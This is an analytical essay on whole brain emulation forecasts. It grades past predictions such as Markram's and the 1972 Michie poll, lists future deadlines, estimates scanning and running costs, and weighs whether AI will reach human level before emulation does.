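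In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute a 50% chance of emulation by 2064 to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. The figure almost certainly comes from version 1.2 of a model Sandberg published in 2014, since versions 1.0 and 1.1 used older computing prices and gave 2059.

The mistake makes the date look like the conclusion of a long technical study that drew on a workshop of specialists, when it came from one man's short model. It also omits that the date is conditional on emulation arriving at all. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models did most of the drafting and that people checked the facts. The use of language models may explain the error, although people also miscite papers.

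### Forecasts that have come due

In 2009 Henry Markram said that scientists could build an artificial human brain within ten years. By 2019 nobody had built a working copy of any mammal's brain. Even if Markram meant only that it was possible with enough support, a lack of support is a weak explanation for the failure, because he went on to lead the well-funded Human Brain Project.

The organisers of a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of AI asked how soon people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Müller and Bostrom published the results. Of the 110 people who answered, 12 said within ten years, which was wrong. Language models now imitate a good deal of human thought, but their designers didn't achieve this by understanding the brain's architecture. Another 15 chose 11 to 25 years, a period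 that ends in 2031.

Müller and Bostrom also describe a 1972 poll in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. Of those who replied, 17% chose 20 years and 19% chose 50 years. Those deadlines fell in 1992 and 2022, and no machine could do everything an intelligent adult can by either date.

Until somebody succeeds, the only forecasts anyone can check are those whose dates have passed, and all of them have to be wrong. This record therefore doesn't show that forecasters are always too optimistic. It is good evidence against Markram's judgement in 2009, but very weak evidence about the judgement of the neuroscientists who chose 2125, who could turn out to be just as wrong by being too pessimistic.

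Forecasts with probabilities are harder to grade. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2022. It didn't arrive, but events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten.

### Forecasts to grade later

In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported that scientists expected full emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly in three to eight years (2029 to 2034). It put a human emulation "a few decades away", nearly the same phrase Ralph Merkle used in 1989.

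The prediction for the fly is much more optimistic than the neuroscientists' survey answers. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance of emulating a worm by 2035, and a fly has hundreds of times as many neurons. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because the survey required behaviour indistinguishable from the animal's. A fly emulation that met this standard in 2034 would surprise most of the respondents, but existing fly models are already close to meeting the easier of the two standards from Zanichelli and colleagues.

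| Claim | Deadline | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute: full fly and zebrafish emulations | 2034 | Either animal still without an emulation |
| Eon Systems: a mouse emulation | March 2028 | No mouse emulation |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues: even odds of a worm emulation | 2045 | Nothing by itself, since even odds allow either result |
| Sandberg: even odds of a human emulation, if one ever arrives | 2064 | Nothing by itself |

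To grade the first two fairly, somebody should choose a definition of emulation now, before anyone knows which models will pass.

Cost estimates, including the earlier ones for mapping fly and mouse brains, are easier to check. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay, estimates that scanning a human brain with today's electron microscopes would cost on the order of $100 billion. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can see its synapses, might reduce that to about $4 billion if engineers combined the best existing parts in one system. Such a system doesn't exist yet, and the estimate covers only the imaging, so a working emulation would cost more. The Allen Institute gave no total cost but expected a human emulation to need roughly an entire data centre.

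### Which route is ahead

Nobody has produced a validated emulation of any animal, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. By contrast, people already pay to use AI systems to write software and documents. Whether frontier AI has reached human level depends on the definition, and nobody has shown that one system can do the work of most human professions.

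The surveys also imply that emulation is unlikely to be the first route to human-level machine intelligence. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent gave a 90% chance of reaching that level by some route by 2075, which leaves a 10% chance that no route succeeds by then. The median neuroscientist gave a 10% chance of a human emulation by the same year. Emulation can come first only if it succeeds by 2075 or no route does, so its chance of coming first is at most 20%. This is only a rough guide, because it combines medians from two groups as if they were one person's beliefs.

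Forecasts for AI have moved earlier since then. Sarma and colleagues report that the latest large survey of AI researchers, from 2023, gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the previous year's survey. The dates still depend heavily on how the milestone is defined, as the same respondents gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. Prediction markets and models based on computing trends now mostly point to the 2030s.

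Paul Christiano guessed in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* that lessons from the brain would put AI ahead of emulation. So far he looks right about the order but less right about the reason, since nobody has publicly traced the gains of frontier AI to newly discovered brain principles. By 2023, people in the emulation field were also worried about AI coming first. Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) lists a talk by David Dalrymple called "Rethinking Uploading Given 10-year AI Timelines", and Sandberg asked in the title of his own talk whether emulation might be "Too Little, Too Late".

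The position of neuromorphic AI depends on the definition.

| What counts as neuromorphic AI | Compared with emulation | Compared with other AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, reinforcement learning and hierarchical perception | Far ahead | Hardly any leading rival is left to compare it with |
| AI that also needs recently discovered brain principles | Probably ahead, but only with small systems | Behind |
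| Byrnes's brain-like AI | Undecided, because nobody has invented the algorithm | Behind |

Bostrom's prediction that emulation research would spill over into neuromorphic AI is also unresolved. Neuromorphic AI in the loosest sense came before whole brain emulation but owed little to emulation research, and it doesn't exist yet under the stricter definitions.

### Measuring the distance

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had an advantage over AI as a project because it seemed to have a well-defined goal, while AI had no clear metric of how far it was from success. This has partly reversed, because AI researchers can now compare systems on many tests, while emulation researchers still have no standard way to evaluate a model.

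AI tests show progress better than they show how much remains. Sarma and colleagues point out that systems often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release, and that test questions can leak into training data. People with similar training still draw very different conclusions about dates from the same results. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for concrete events instead, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project by itself, or AI automating more than half of AI research.

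Researchers can always compare a model with the animal, so emulation still has a clear goal in that respect. But nobody has a scale for measuring progress towards it, so a fly model that predicts feeding well but can't learn might be most of the way to an emulation or hardly started.

### Whether AI could speed up emulation

If AI reaches human level first, it might help people emulate brains much sooner than neuroscientists expect, though according to the 2026 essay this would take at least about a year. Much of today's work would cost almost nothing because capable AI could do it. For example, correcting the tracing of a human brain would take people about 300 billion hours, at 3.5 hours per neuron.

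Preparing the tissue would still take several weeks. Researchers might also have to grow neurons in dishes to learn how they change with experience, and these neurons need one to three months to mature. Scanning destroys the brain, so a careful team would want to emulate a mouse before a person. The author thinks these physical steps would take six months if everything worked at the first attempt, and quite possibly more than a year.

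That estimate disagrees with the surveys, whose dates for machines outperforming people at everything (2047) and for the first human emulation (2125) are 78 years apart. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues don't report whether their respondents allowed for help from advanced AI, and many may not have. But the shorter estimate depends on how many measurements researchers need to learn the rules by which neurons change. The essay puts the cost of a million measurements at roughly $100 million and of a hundred million at $5 billion to $10 billion, and nobody knows which of these is closer to the number needed.

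The author also doubts that the emulations would be useful. Running one might take about 20,000 high-end AI chips, which would cost $40,000 an hour at $2 per chip per hour. If the emulation ran at five times human speed, each hour's worth of human work would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional. Computing could become much cheaper before neuroscience is ready, as it does in some of Sandberg's scenarios, and emulations might then cost less than people. But the AI systems competing for the same work would become cheaper too.

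Emulations might still matter where people want a human mind in particular. Supporters suggest copying trusted people to help oversee powerful AI, or studying an emulation to learn about human values. The author thinks ordinary people could do most of this at far lower cost, and that the case for emulation is strongest if the world has agreed to halt AI development. The author puts the chance of such a halt, in a world where emulations would also be useful, at about 1%. This figure is a guess, but the argument depends little on it, because without a halt emulations would have to compete with AI that kept improving.

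If human-level AI helps to build an emulation, then emulation was not the first route to human level. Less capable AI could still help emulation get there first, and software already does most of the neuron tracing in fly brains. But AI would have to speed up emulation more than it speeds up AI research, which seems unlikely while AI companies use their own systems to build the next ones. It would be more likely if governments stopped the development of more capable AI but let neuroscientists keep using existing systems.
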